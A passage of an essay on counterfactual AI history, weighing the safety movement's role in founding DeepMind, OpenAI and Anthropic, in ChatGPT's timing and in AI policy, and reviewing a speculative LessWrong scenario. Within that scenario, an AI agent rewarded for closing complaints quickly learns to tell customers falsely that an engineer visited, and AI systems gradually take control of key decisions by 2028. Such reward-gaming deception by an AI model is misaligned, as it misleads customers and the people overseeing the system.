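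A British summit in late 2023 still looks more likely than not, since Sunak wanted one and the heads of the AI companies were willing to come. It would probably have dealt more with cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, which security officials already understood, and less with people losing control of AI. General attention to AI would have been almost exactly the same.

### The movement's part in starting the companies

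The deep version removes the people and ideas as well as the grants. This is a far bigger change because members of the safety movement, or people who took its ideas seriously, helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The link to DeepMind is mostly an introduction to an investor. DeepMind's founders already wanted to build general AI. Shane Legg had finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008, and Demis Hassabis had been interested in thinking machines since he was a boy. They needed money, and few investors then took the goal seriously. In 2010 they came to San Francisco for a conference that Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute had helped organise. Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, the investor who paid for much of the institute's work, and Thiel became DeepMind's first major backer. Tallinn invested as well. The introduction and the money are well documented,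 but it is much less certain that DeepMind would have failed without them, since two determined founders might have found another willing billionaire within a year or two.

OpenAI owed more to the movement's ideas. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and recommended Bostrom's book. That May he told Musk by email that if somebody was going to build such a machine, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI in December. Google was ahead partly because it had bought DeepMind, so without DeepMind, Musk would have lacked much of his motive. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai". He was partly teasing a fierce opponent, but his writing from 2015 also suggests that the movement's ideas influenced the decision.

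OpenAI did not need safety donors' money to get started. The Chronicle of Philanthropy calls Open Philanthropy an early backer but dates its $30 million to 2017, more than a year after the company began.

Safety researchers also helped to develop the technology behind ChatGPT. In 2017 Christiano, Dario Amodei, Legg and others published a method of training an AI on people's preferences, which OpenAI later used on ChatGPT. Amodei wanted to try the method on a model that could discuss human values, so he began working with Alec Radford, who had built the first GPT model. Karen Hao reports in her book about OpenAI that Amodei then pushed to train GPT-3 on 10,000 of Microsoft's chips at once, while colleagues preferred a more gradual approach. But Radford, Altman and Ilya Sutskever also wanted larger models, for reasons that had little to do with the movement.

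Anthropic has the strongest link to earlier safety funding. Amodei and the other founders left OpenAI partly over safety. Tallinn led their first investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and FTX invested about $500 million the next year. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, was one of the movement's largest donors. Without these people, Claude would not have existed, and OpenAI would not have heard the rumours about it in November 2022 that hurried ChatGPT's launch.

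If every link were removed, ChatGPT would almost certainly not have appeared in November 2022. It is much harder to judge how long something like it would have taken to appear. Hao argues that no other company in China or Silicon Valley would spend unlimited sums on larger language models until ChatGPT showed that they could make money. At Google, Jeff Dean wanted to combine the company's computing power to train one giant model, but its leaders did not agree until the code red.

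Google's history suggests a shorter delay. Its researchers invented the transformer in 2017 while working on translation, and it published a paper on its chatbot Meena several months before OpenAI let anyone use GPT-3. So neither the main technical idea nor Google's interest in chatbots depended on OpenAI. PaLM is weaker evidence, because Google built it after GPT-3 had shown what a very large model could do. Without the movement, Google might have had a good chatbot by the mid-2020s but no rival pushing it to release one.

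### A quiet arrival

A speculative essay on LessWrong describes a possible alternative history in which Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, Hinton and Russell are never worried, and nobody outside science fiction takes general AI seriously. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist, but the author does not describe this world as safer.

Without earlier safety funding, the early breakthroughs still happen, but more slowly. Researchers at Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese companies lead the field. They develop the transformer for translation and see no reason to make their models enormous. In 2021, cloud computing companies begin to sell language models as one more technical service. The models' abilities fall between those of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The companies spend little on training them with human feedback because customers can deal with rude answers themselves.

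In this scenario, businesses are using language models to write sales pitches and answer customers by 2023. Hobbyists have a separate market of small, free models and are the first to notice that models work much better when trained on far more data. They can't afford to take this further, and the large companies quietly copy them over the next few years. Journalists write about biased answers and leaked data, but there is no argument about extinction, and readers get used to correcting the machines' mistakes.

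The first serious failures come in 2025, after language models have spread through back offices. A telephone company rewards its AI agent for closing complaints quickly, and the agent learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited. A financial firm goes bankrupt after its models keep citing research they wrote themselves. Companies respond by buying software to monitor their systems, and nobody calls for a pause. In 2026 regulators deal with each kind of accident separately. One regulator requires a person to check any system that makes too many commitments per hour.

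Then progress speeds up. Companies have finally learned that larger models are better, and chips have improved, so they can train a model the size of GPT-4 for a few million dollars instead of a hundred million or more. In 2027 they spend billions and jump to models several generations ahead, which they immediately use inside their own businesses while outsiders think progress has stalled. By 2028 AI systems make so many decisions in logistics, finance and companies' daily operations that people are giving up control, and safety becomes urgent when it is probably too late.

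The main idea is that computing power builds up during a delay. Kaj Sotala made a similar argument about a later ChatGPT, but in this story nobody has spent the extra years thinking about the danger. The author admits that "none of this is evidence" and offers the story as a caution against imagining that a world without a safety movement would be like ours but slower, with more time to prepare.

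The story has obvious weaknesses as a counterfactual. It requires more than one change to the past, as one reader suspected. Removing Yudkowsky's conversations would not have stopped Hinton from noticing that digital models share knowledge better than brains do. In the story, the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips, also licenses its technology to Intel, Nvidia and other chip companies during the pandemic. This makes chips more plentiful in 2027 and helps produce the sudden ending, but it has little to do with whether anyone worried about AI. The story depends on a long series of such steps, and the chance that all of them would happen is small even if each is plausible.

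One commenter thought that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or anyone like them would look much like ours, at least up to 2025. Progress might be six months to a year behind, with different people in charge and less attention to doom. The commenter argued that the ambition to build thinking machines was already everywhere. Philosophy students read about the Turing test, a computer had beaten the world chess champion on television, and writers such as Ray Kurzweil were predicting when computers would overtake people. Once neural networks improved, somebody would have tried to make them talk. On this view, when Yudkowsky introduced founders to investors, he sped up something that would have happened anyway with other people.

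The author replied that this assumes technology is predetermined. Investors and engineers knew how solar and nuclear power worked but largely neglected both for a couple of decades. If Microsoft and Facebook had led AI development with the aims they had then, they might not have focused on language models at all. The author also noted that companies whose founders worried about safety differ from those whose founders did not, and doubted that engineers would pay attention to the risk if nobody had spent a decade working out the theory.

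The comparison with solar power is not very strong, because early solar panels were too expensive to compete, whereas a useful chatbot could find customers as soon as it existed. Meena is also evidence that a company without the movement's ambitions would have built one. The argument about founders is stronger. Anthropic withheld Claude in 2022, and its founders' worries are the obvious reason. Meta's leaders, who had no such worries, took far fewer precautions with LLaMA. But founders' attitudes are better evidence of how a company will treat a dangerous model than of whether anyone will build it.

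Another reader considered how AI risk might still have drawn attention without earlier safety funding. A company selling artificial companions might have discovered large language models independently, and some of its users might have killed themselves after talking to them. Politicians would then have asked what values these machines should have. The reader later decided that this was unlikely, because so little had been done about the behaviour of Meta's chatbots. In any case, the debate would have been about vulnerable users, and someone would still have had to connect it to the fate of humanity.

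In the deep version, a surge of general attention looks unlikely in 2023 but still probable by 2030. Fear of catastrophe might have come later still. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, so someone would have rediscovered the idea. But there might have been no trained researchers to say what to do about it.

### Whether policy needed the movement

A sceptic on the movement's own forum has argued that AI policy would have developed much the same way without any of this. The sceptic cited Australia, where a nonprofit from the movement had lobbied for a national AI safety institute. In its statements about the institute, the government mostly stressed deepfake pornography and jobs, so the sceptic thought it might have set up the institute anyway. Companies also have commercial reasons to study how their models work, because customers don't want to buy a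 machine nobody understands.

For most AI policy this is probably right. The EU proposed its AI Act and the White House published its blueprint on discrimination and privacy before ChatGPT was released, and neither was mainly about extinction. Voters and unions would have demanded action on deepfakes and jobs even if Open Philanthropy had not existed.

Australia is a poor example, though. Britain had already set up an institute, with staff and partners from the safety nonprofits, and other countries had copied it before Australia's government considered one. An Australian minister could adopt the British model to deal with deepfakes without caring about its origins. Without the safety movement, Australia might have had an office for online harms under some other name.

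A supporter replied that getting a policy or an organisation sooner was worth something, even if it would have come without the movement. That is reasonable if the policy arrives before the danger it is meant to address. But if the movement also brought the danger forward by the same number of years, getting safety institutes earlier gave the world no extra time to use them.
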